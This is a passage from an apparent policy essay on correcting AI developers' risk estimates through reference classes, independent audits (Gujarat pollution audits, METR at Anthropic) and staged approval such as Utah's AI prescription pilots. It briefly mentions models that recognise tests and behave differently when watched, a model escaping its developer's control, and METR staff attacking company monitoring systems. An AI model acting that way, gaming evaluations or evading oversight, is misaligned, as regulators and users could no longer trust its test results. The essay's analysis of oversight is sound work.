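By the time the pool is large, many of its cases will be out of date. A regulator that had learned from older models to believe half of the apparent safety would adjust an estimate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. But if the tests had since become much noisier (σ = 2), perhaps because new models get nearly everything right on them, the correct figure would be about 1 in 2,500.

A second assessor can repeat a test without waiting for an accident, and can retest refused systems as well as approved ones. If the retest is right on average and its noise is independent of the original test's, the regulator can use it in place of the unknown true risk. The regulator plots each retest against the developer's original estimate and fits a line. In the running example, the line has a slope of one half, the same fraction as in the shrinkage formula, so the regulator doesn't have to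 work out μ, τ and σ separately.

This works even if the regulator retests only approved systems, but it takes more retests because their estimates are all low and close together. Retesting 57 randomly chosen applicants would estimate the slope about as precisely as retesting all 240 approved systems. With 100 random retests, the fitted slope could still easily be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67, so the estimate required for approval could be anywhere from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in a million.

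Retests are probably the best available record, but they miss errors that both assessors share, such as those that arise when a model recognizes that it is being tested. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are also a weak guide to the noise in risk estimates, because METR relied partly on the company's own evidence.

Reports of accidents and near misses come from real use, so a model can't improve its record by recognizing a test and behaving better. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that covers the most advanced models, developers must report incidents within 2 to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. They must also analyse the causes and include relevant patterns among near misses. But the required information doesn't include how much people had used the model or how often its developer had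 expected such an incident. Without those two figures, a regulator can't tell whether ten incidents are many or few.

The record also contains no catastrophes, but that is almost no evidence that the risk is as low as 1 in 10,000. To learn more from the record, the regulator would have to assume that developers who misjudge small failures misjudge disasters by a similar factor. That assumption is plausible when the same safeguard is meant to prevent both, but little supports it for a kind of failure that has never happened.

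A new model belongs to many classes of similar cases. Its developer could compare it with its own earlier models, with all chatbots, or with other models trained with a similar amount of computing power. If the typical risk is 1 in 1,000 in one class and 1 in 10,000 in another, the adjustment raises an estimate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 with the first class but only to 1 in 32,000 with the second. Transport planners have the same freedom. Flyvbjerg reports average cost overruns of 20 percent for roads and 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, so the promoter of a road with a long tunnel would prefer to call it a road. A regulator should therefore assign the class itself, before it sees the estimate.

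### Safety margins in the EU's code of practice

The EU's code comes close to requiring such a correction. When a developer judges whether a model's risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that accounts for possible improvements in the model after the assessment, ways around the safeguards, and weaknesses in the assessment itself. The code's examples of such weaknesses include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a reference class measures.

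The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must fix their criteria for acceptable risk in advance. They must also describe their margins in their report to the Commission, so officials can at least question a margin that was set without considering past errors.

No single margin would suit every developer. In the running example, a developer whose typical error is a factor of 3 needs an estimate 1.8 times lower than the limit for the corrected risk to meet the limit. With a typical error of a factor of 10, the estimate must be 10 times lower, and with a factor of 100 it must be 10,000 times lower. Instead of setting one margin, the Commission could require developers to derive it from the measured accuracy of their tests.

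Many estimates under the code will be impossible to correct this way because they won't be numbers. A developer may describe a risk with a word such as "moderate", and developers normally define their risk tiers by what a model can do. If a developer rates ten models "moderate" and one of them causes serious harm, nobody can say whether the rating was wrong.

The code does ask for one kind of forecast that officials could score. For risks with defined tiers, developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which officials can later compare with the date such a model arrived. If a developer's models keep crossing tiers earlier than forecast, the developer is underestimating how fast its models improve, and its next forecast should be moved earlier.

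### The rule for "similarly safe" models

The code also lets a developer compare a new model with a single earlier one. The earlier model qualifies as a "safe reference model" if it has been through the full risk assessment and its developer judged the risk acceptable, or if it was already on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the earlier model well and have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable.

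A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm.
- Its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities are no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

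The developer then doesn't have to get independent evaluators to test the new model for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to study it afterwards. The rule makes sense for a smaller or weaker version of a model that millions of people have used for a year, because qualified evaluators are scarce and have more dangerous models to examine.

However, the rule relies on a reference class with only one member, which was itself selected through approval. In the running example, an approved system is typically 8 times as risky as its developer estimated. If a new model really is as safe as the reference and its developer reuses the reference's estimate, that estimate is wrong by the same factor. Comparing ten models with the same reference therefore provides little more evidence than comparing one.

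The comparison is noisy, and the code doesn't limit how many reference models a developer may consider. If a new model's true capability exceeds that of earlier models by the test's typical error, it has a 24 percent chance of scoring no higher than a single reference model named in advance. The chance rises to 55 percent if the developer can pick whichever of five equally capable earlier models scored highest.

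Small increases in risk can also compound. The criteria don't rule out using a similarly safe model that has completed its own assessment as the reference for the next one. If each model were 20 percent riskier than the one before, a difference that quick tests could easily miss, the tenth model after the original would be about six times as risky as the original.

The code offers some protection against these problems by requiring developers to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors in the comparison. If a reference model loses its status, they must find another or do the work they skipped within six months. The Commission could strengthen the rule by requiring every comparison to trace back to a model that outside evaluators have tested.

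### The minimum record a regulator must keep

To use shrinkage, a regulator needs more than a file of approved applications. For every system that a developer submits, it should record:

- the exact version, the date, and the reference class that the regulator assigned;
- the first risk estimate and every later revision, as a number with a range;
- which tests the developer ran, how many times, and who ran them;
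- the limit in force at the time and whether the regulator approved or refused the system, or the developer withdrew it;
- the results of independent retests on a random sample of all submitted systems;
- how much people used the system after release, and how often each predicted type of failure occurred.

A regulator that lacks the original estimates risks being too optimistic, as in Jehiel's model. If it doesn't have the details of testing, it can't tell a precise estimate from a noisy one and has to treat all developers alike. The approval limit also matters because changing it changes the average error among approved systems, even if developers estimate risk as well as before.

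Refused and withdrawn systems are the cases a regulator is most likely to leave out of the record, since nobody will use them. Including them widens the range of estimates, which makes the fitted line more precise, and shows whether estimates are too low for all systems or only for those that passed. Withdrawn applications need the same treatment as refusals, because otherwise a developer could keep a bad result out of the record by withdrawing before the decision.

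Under the EU's code, a developer must give the Commission a model report only for a model it puts on the market, so the Commission need not receive the risk estimate for a model the developer assessed but held back. Developers must keep risk management records for at least ten years and incident reports for at least five, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. With so few new models each year, five years of incident reports may not be enough to build a useful reference class.

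Developers might object that figures for unreleased models would reveal their plans to competitors. The regulator could keep those figures confidential and publish only the fitted correction and the number of cases used to fit it.

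## Independent audits of the developer's estimate

A regulator can use a record of past errors to judge how far to trust developers' estimates in general. An audit, in which someone other than the developer assesses the developer's claims, provides a second opinion on the particular system the regulator has to judge.

### What a second estimate adds

Suppose the regulator in the running example has approved its 240 systems and now pays auditors to estimate the risk of each one. The auditors' tests are as noisy as the developers', but their errors are independent of the developers' errors. Because the regulator did not choose these systems for their audit results, the auditors' estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. The typical audited risk is 1 in 8,200, the same as the typical true risk, while the developers' typical estimate was 1 in 68,000.

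A single audit is still typically off by a factor of ten, so it is weak evidence about any one system. But the regulator can learn how misleading the applications were from a modest number of audits. After auditing 25 approved systems chosen at random, it could usually conclude that the true risk was between 3 and 26 times the stated risk.

The regulator could instead order the audit before it decides, average the two estimates on the logarithmic scale, and apply its limit to the average. For approved systems, the average would understate the true risk by a factor of about 3.7. Some selection effect would remain because a low average is still partly due to luck.

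The regulator could also require both estimates to pass. Systems would then pass the audit partly because the auditor underestimated their risk. As with two drug trials, 113 systems would pass, and both estimates would be about 4.6 times too low. The same thing happens if the regulator audits approved systems later and withdraws the ones that fail. The audit estimates were right on average for all 240 systems, but they are too low for the 113 that remain.

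| Use of the audit | Systems on the market | Typical true risk | Typical figure the regulator relies on | How many times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 240 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 68,000 | 8 |
| Fresh estimate after approval | 240 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 |
| Average of both, before approval | 207 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 49,000 | 3.7 |
| Both must pass | 113 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 98,000 | 4.6 |

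Requiring two passes gives the safest market in the table, but mainly because it refuses the most systems. If the regulator instead averaged the estimates and tightened its limit to about 1 in 30,000, it would also approve 113 systems, and their typical true risk would be 1 in 24,000. Averaging does slightly better because it uses how far each estimate is from the limit, not just whether it passes.

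Makers of safe systems gain from audits too. A regulator that uses shrinkage should believe half of the apparent safety when it has one estimate and two thirds when it averages two. With the second estimate, it could approve 110 systems instead of 79, and the approved systems would be slightly safer.

These gains shrink when the auditor reuses the developer's tests. If the auditor inherits half of the developer's error, the audited figures for approved systems are about 2.9 times too low. Averaging before the decision also helps less. If the auditor's total noise is unchanged, the averages for approved systems are 5.7 times too low instead of 3.7. An audit that inherits the whole error adds no information.

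Reviews of AI risk reports take a good deal of their evidence from the developer. Even if Anthropic improved its staff surveys as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends, the next reviewer would still depend on answers that Anthropic collected from its own employees.

### Changing who hires the auditor

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

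The old system had strict rules on paper. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. Even so, 29 percent of ordinary audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many false readings lay just inside the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings would have been.

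Low audit prices suggest that some auditors never took the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new arrangement, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
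- A common pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors in the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some firms audited plants under both arrangements at the same time, and the difference also appeared when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one arrangement with its reports under the other. Better firms joining the new arrangement therefore does not fully explain the difference.

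Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A reputation for leniency would still win an auditor repeat business if re-checks were the only change, and the plant and its auditor could still make a side deal if the only change were higher pay. Some separate evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from the random assignment.

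### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company or bank that sells bonds usually pays an agency to judge how likely investors are to get their money back. The seller can also shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and using the most favourable one. This would make published ratings too generous even if every agency were honest and right on average, just as filing the lowest of three risk estimates understates the risk.

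Two 2011 studies summarized by Duflo and colleagues show that the agencies' own incentives also matter. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of security, built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked at the same agency, shopping between agencies can't explain the gap.

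Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study measures how much companies add to this bias by shopping for ratings, so the evidence from ratings is stronger for the effect of who pays the agency than for the effect of who chooses it.

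In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with credit rating agencies that they would be paid upfront for ratings. Paying in advance gives an agency less reason to please a seller who might walk away, but it does not stop the seller from collecting several opinions and publishing one. An AI regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to register every audit before it starts, as drug companies must with their trials.

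### Audits that governments and companies have promised

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

An annual audit often comes after a model is on sale. That is too late to prevent a bad release, but it is the right time to measure the selection effect, provided the auditors make their own risk estimates. If they only check whether a developer followed its published framework, they could pass a company whose estimates were all ten times too low.

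The White House accord has a faster timetable but looser terms. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. An auditor hired on time may have to wait a month for standards to check the company against. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which is the feature of the old Gujarat system that the experiment removed.

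Other designs are still proposals, and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes many of them from industry, legislators and officials. Some would create a market of private organizations that certify models against particular claims or requirements. Others would set up a single independent or semi-independent body to test models. Developers could not choose their tester if there were only one, but any mistake in its methods would affect every model it tested. Mistakes would vary more among several certifiers, but developers would come to favor the lenient ones unless someone else assigned the certifiers.

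An audit's usefulness also depends on what it examines. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. An honest audit of a frontier model would be no more useful if it addressed the wrong question.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's work inside Anthropic is the closest thing to a working audit of a frontier developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

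METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to assess how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. The staff also saw figures on how Anthropic trains its models, including the computing power it uses, benchmark scores for internal models, and the company's forecasts for a future model. Few outside assessors have had nearly this much evidence.

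Readers of the assessment saw much less evidence than METR did. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

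These terms make it hard for Anthropic to turn an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one. But they prevent anyone else from repeating the analysis, so an error by METR could go unnoticed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that listed the gaps in British law, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that it would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

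The worry about competitors is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against publishing the full report than against showing it to a few officials bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena it. A second team with the same access could then check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's estimate.

Wider access carries a security risk. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

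### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. The essay is polemical, but several of its points are specific:

- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw.
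- METR takes no cash from AI developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars.
- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the donors intended the money for METR all along, but concedes this is impossible to prove.

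METR, by contrast, says it is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It lists the free tokens it receives, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It also promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it could not remove. According to an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Some of the criticism is therefore about how Anthropic presents the arrangement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

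METR's rules on money are stricter than those of some other evaluators. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of the group's 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) favours charging the evaluated company a market rate, so long as the fee never depends on the result. That condition protects the current report, but the company can still decline to hire the evaluator again.

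The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, has gaps of this kind. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve member organizations include METR and Transluce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the forum because its members share staff and funders. A follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that AEF-1 does not check for pending job offers from the developer. The standard also does not address the hope of future access, which a developer might deny to an evaluator that publishes a harsh report.

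If Gyges and Bak-Coleman are right about these ties, evaluators who trained together and share donors may also share assumptions about which dangers matter. A second opinion from the same circle would then contain part of the same error as the first, even if everyone were scrupulous.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, most recently over whether the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, so it isn't just repeating the company's views. But nobody knows what METR would have written if it hadn't needed Anthropic's consent to return. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently once the plants could no longer choose them, which suggests that auditors' terms of work matter more than their character. Revocable access is therefore probably the most serious of Gyges's objections. METR's small staff makes its estimates noisier and more dependent on Anthropic's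 evidence, but doesn't push them in either direction.

### What carries over from Gujarat

| | Ordinary Gujarat audits | The experiment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A common pool | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Who re-checks the work | Hardly anybody | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | Nobody can do so fully from the redacted report |
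| Who receives the full findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | Anthropic and METR |

Payment from a common pool would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge each developer a levy and use the money to pay auditors a fixed fee and buy the tokens they need. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient auditor. They would also have to give access to whichever auditor the regulator sent, so auditors would not have to fear losing access.

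Random assignment would work less well for AI systems because there are few qualified auditors. If only three teams can assess whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer will soon know all of them, and some of their staff may have worked with the developer's staff. Random assignment would still stop the developer from picking the most lenient team, but it could not ensure that the auditor and developer were strangers, as it probably did in Gujarat.

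AI audits are harder to re-check than pollution audits. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment, so the researchers could tell which auditors were accurate. An AI auditor has no instrument that measures the true risk of a catastrophe. A second team can repeat a test to check whether the first team ran it properly, but both may get the same misleading result.

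Unannounced audits also lose some of their value when applied to AI. Plant operators in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their pollution controls on those days, which is one reason to audit without notice. A regulator can test an AI model without warning its developer, but a model that recognizes tests from their content could still behave differently during them.

Paying auditors for accuracy could do harm if the regulator measured accuracy by agreement with a second auditor. Each auditor would earn more by giving the answer it expected from the other, so one that had spotted a danger everyone else missed would lose money by reporting it.

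A better way to score auditors is to have someone plant known flaws in copies of a model, then count how many the auditor finds. This is based on a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Suppose the auditor finds 80 percent of the planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the regulator thought there was a 30 percent chance that a new model had a serious flaw, a clean audit would lower that to about 8 percent. That figure would be too low if real flaws were harder to find than planted ones, which is likely for dangers nobody has thought of.

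The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that could close plants or cut off their electricity. METR has no such power over Anthropic, and the White House pledges are voluntary. More honest audits of AI would still give the public better information, but developers would have less reason than Gujarat's plants to reduce the risk.

### A written case against release

Developers increasingly present their risk estimates as part of a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Most outside reviewers start from that document. They can find weak steps in the argument but may miss a danger the developer left out. METR said the practices used in its first review of Anthropic would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the process. It also saw a need for outsiders to make their own assessments, with different ideas about what might go wrong.

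A regulator could commission an opposing risk case, in which a separate team sets out the strongest evidence that the system is too dangerous to release. Suppose the developer has a 20 percent chance of overlooking the most dangerous way its system could fail, and so does the opposing team. If the two work independently, the chance that both overlook it is 4 percent. If the opposing team starts from the developer's safety case and adopts its list of dangers half of the time, that chance rises to 12 percent. The opposing team should therefore write its own list before it reads the safety case.

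One objection to paying people to argue against release is that they will always find something to say, so the regulator learns nothing from the existence of an alarming report. The regulator might also side with whoever writes better. Averaging the two sides' estimates would be the wrong response. If the developer states a risk of 1 in 100,000 and its opponents state 1 in 100, the average on the logarithmic scale is about 1 in 3,200, but there is no particular reason to think that figure is right when both sides are arguing for a conclusion.

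The disagreement is more useful for deciding what to test. If the developer relies on its monitoring to catch a misbehaving model, the opposing team can try to get past the monitoring. METR has done this at two companies. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another research group, later spent three weeks doing the same with OpenAI's monitoring. The regulator could pay a flat fee for the opposing case and a bonus for each flaw that a third party confirms. Opponents would then earn more by demonstrating a weakness than by telling a frightening story, but they would earn no bonus for dangers that nobody can safely demonstrate.

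## Approving in stages and learning after release

Retests, audits and statistical corrections are all meant to give the regulator a better risk estimate before release. With approval in stages, less depends on that estimate, because the regulator lets a small group use the system first and allows wider use only if the outcomes are good enough.

Suppose a developer states that its medical chatbot will seriously harm 1 in 10,000 patients, but the true rate is 8 in 10,000. This eightfold understatement is typical in the running example. If a million people use the chatbot, it will harm about 800 of them instead of 100. Suppose instead that the regulator admits only 10,000 patients at first and stops the release if the chatbot harms four or more. The chatbot will harm eight on average, so the regulator will stop the release 96 percent of the time. The expected number of people harmed falls from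 800 to about 42. If the developer's figure were right, the regulator would mistakenly stop the release only 2 percent of the time.

The developer's estimate was 8 times too low with or without staging, but staging reduces the harm from that error because few people use the chatbot while the regulator still relies on the estimate.

### When a trial is worth the delay

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out when a regulator should require a trial on a test group before full release. Their model has two periods. In the first, the regulator either allows full release or limits the system to a test group. In the second, it uses what it has learned to decide whether to allow full release or make the developer withdraw the system.

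Suppose a million people would each gain $100 a year from an AI system. Each user would also cause $20 a year of harm to other people if the system is safe and $1,000 if it is dangerous. A one-year test on 400,000 people would show which it is, while a test on 100,000 people would have a 50 percent chance of doing so.

If the regulator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the system is dangerous, the expected harm is $69 per user, less than the $100 benefit, so it should allow full release at once. Society can expect to gain $31 million in the first year and $76 million in the second. The second-year gain is larger because the regulator will withdraw the system if it has proved dangerous. Testing on 400,000 people first would lower the total from $107 million to about $88 million, because everyone else would wait a year for the benefit.

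If the chance is 20 percent, the expected harm is $216 per user, so each user in the first year costs society $116 on average. A limited test can still be worthwhile. There is an 80 percent chance that the system is safe and will bring a net gain of $80 per user in the second year, which makes an expected gain of $64. The best size for the test is

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

N is the number of potential users, and κ is the number needed for a conclusive test. The lower α is, the more the regulator learns from a small test. Here α is 0.5. Λ is the expected later gain per user divided by the expected loss per test user, which is 64/116 if both years count equally. The regulator should therefore test on about 190,000 people, which would give it a 69 percent chance of finding out whether the system is safe.

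At the second stage, the regulator again compares the benefit with the harm it now expects. If the test was inconclusive, the expected harm is still $216 and the developer must withdraw the system. Even an informative test can leave some uncertainty, so a regulator may be right to refuse a system that behaved well if severe harm is still likely enough.

### Why a tax on harm is not enough

Economists usually propose taxing harm to third parties at an amount equal to the harm. If the developer paid for all the harm its system caused, and agreed with the regulator about the risk, it would make the same choices as the regulator. But suppose the developer thinks its system has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, while the regulator thinks the chance is 20 percent. The developer expects to pay about $30 per user in tax and can charge up to $100, so it releases the system to everyone.

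The regulator could instead charge the $216 it expects in advance. That prevents an immediate full release, but the developer is almost sure that a test would end in approval, so it would test on about 290,000 people instead of 190,000. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on the developer's beliefs, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A direct limit on the number of users avoids the problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could achieve the same result by confiscating the developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the best plan, but such a tax is effectively a limit on users.

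The model covers honest disagreement but not misstatement, and it assumes that everyone sees the test results. A developer that could choose the testers or hide complaints might still get a dangerous system approved. The model also leaves out the fixed costs of a test, so its solution includes at least a small test whenever immediate full release is too risky.

An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), also counted attacks by hired experts as testing, but the revision analyses only release to a limited group of users. Its example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Developers may therefore run such tests voluntarily. But in the paper's model, they either admit too many people to the test or skip it and release to everyone, because they are more optimistic than the regulator and bear only part of the harm.

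### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a staged trial of Nolla Health's app, which prescribes acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app uses facial images and clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. It is for adults only and doesn't cover severe acne.

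| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample of prescriptions |

For the third stage, ASCO reports weekly reviews, but ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

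Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 percent of the app's recommendations in real cases. The pilot gradually replaces that figure with new observations, but the 100 cases in the first stage are too few to measure agreement precisely. If the true agreement rate were 92 percent, the app would still reach that stage's 95 percent target about 18 percent of the time. Utah set stricter targets for another company, Legion, which needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

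The state can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO that the pilot raises the question of whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission.

### What 500 cases without a failure prove

If a system has had no failures in n independent cases, its failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The probability that a system with failure rate p has no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The upper bound is 3 percent after 100 cases without a failure, 0.6 percent after 500, and 0.01 percent after about 30,000.

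Nolla's first 100 patients don't count toward this bound, because physicians can block a harmful prescription during the first stage. The second stage tests the app on its own, and if all 500 of its patients avoid a serious adverse event, the bound is 0.6 percent. If 50,000 people then used the app in the third stage, that rate would mean 300 serious adverse events. The real rate is probably far lower, judging by decades of experience with acne treatments, but the pilot can't add much to that experience.

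Approving in stages also creates a selection effect. If ten companies each ran such a pilot with 500 cases, and every product seriously harmed 1 patient in 500 on average, three or four products would still finish with a clean record. The state should therefore judge those products by their results in the next stage, not by their pilot records.

At 500 patients every eight weeks, it would take about nine years to reach 30,000. If the regulator instead let the total double every eight weeks after the first 500, the total would pass 30,000 in less than a year, and the developer's sales would still grow only as fast as its record. Each new stage would have as many patients as all the earlier ones together, so even if the failure rate were at the upper bound of 3/n, the regulator would expect no more than three failures per stage.

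### Rare catastrophes and irreversible releases

Approving in stages works best for harms that are common enough to appear early and easy to reverse, such as a rash that clears up when the patient stops using a cream. Regulators learn almost nothing this way about rare catastrophes, because a year would very likely pass without one even if the true risk were ten times the estimate.

Limiting the number of users may not limit this kind of risk in proportion, because a model that escapes its developer's control could do as much damage with a thousand customers as with a million. The first users may also be unrepresentative. If the developer admits only organizations it trusts, their record is weak evidence of how criminals would use the model. And a model that can detect close monitoring may behave well until the last stage.

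When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define the trained model, the release is irreversible because anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall the copies. Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. The regulator then has no use for a test and allows any system whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, including the one with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous.

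That rule is too permissive when the developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still shut off access. Once the weights are published, nobody can withdraw the system if it proves dangerous. In the example, publishing them at once is worth $62 million over two years, while offering the model through the developer's servers for a year and publishing the weights only if it proves safe is worth $107 million. These figures exclude any extra benefits or harms of open weights. A trial can therefore be justified even for a system that looks worth releasing, provided a year of use would reveal the danger.

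### Making the feedback reliable

A clean record is weaker evidence if companies don't report every failure. If they report only half, the upper bound on the failure rate after 500 cases with no reported failure is 1.2 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Officials also need to know how many cases there were, and incident reports under the EU's code don't include that number. Utah requires Legion to report monthly how many renewals its system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients.

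Who collects the data also matters. A third company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. The results from its first five months came from its own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has started an independent review. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says the company and the state adjusted the scope of the data by mutual agreement, starting with the main safety measures. Putting safety first is sensible, but a company with a say in what it reports could steer officials away from its weak points.

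The regulator also has to be able and willing to stop a trial. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board complained that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The pilot continued, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the company had to show consistent safety before the next phase.

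That reply works better for obvious errors, which the physicians can catch, than for another of the board's worries. The board feared that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A physician might agree with each renewal, so this harm would not show up in the agreement rate.

An expiry date makes an approval easier to end, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that something has gone wrong. Nolla's contract with Utah lasts 12 months, after which the company needs an extension (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

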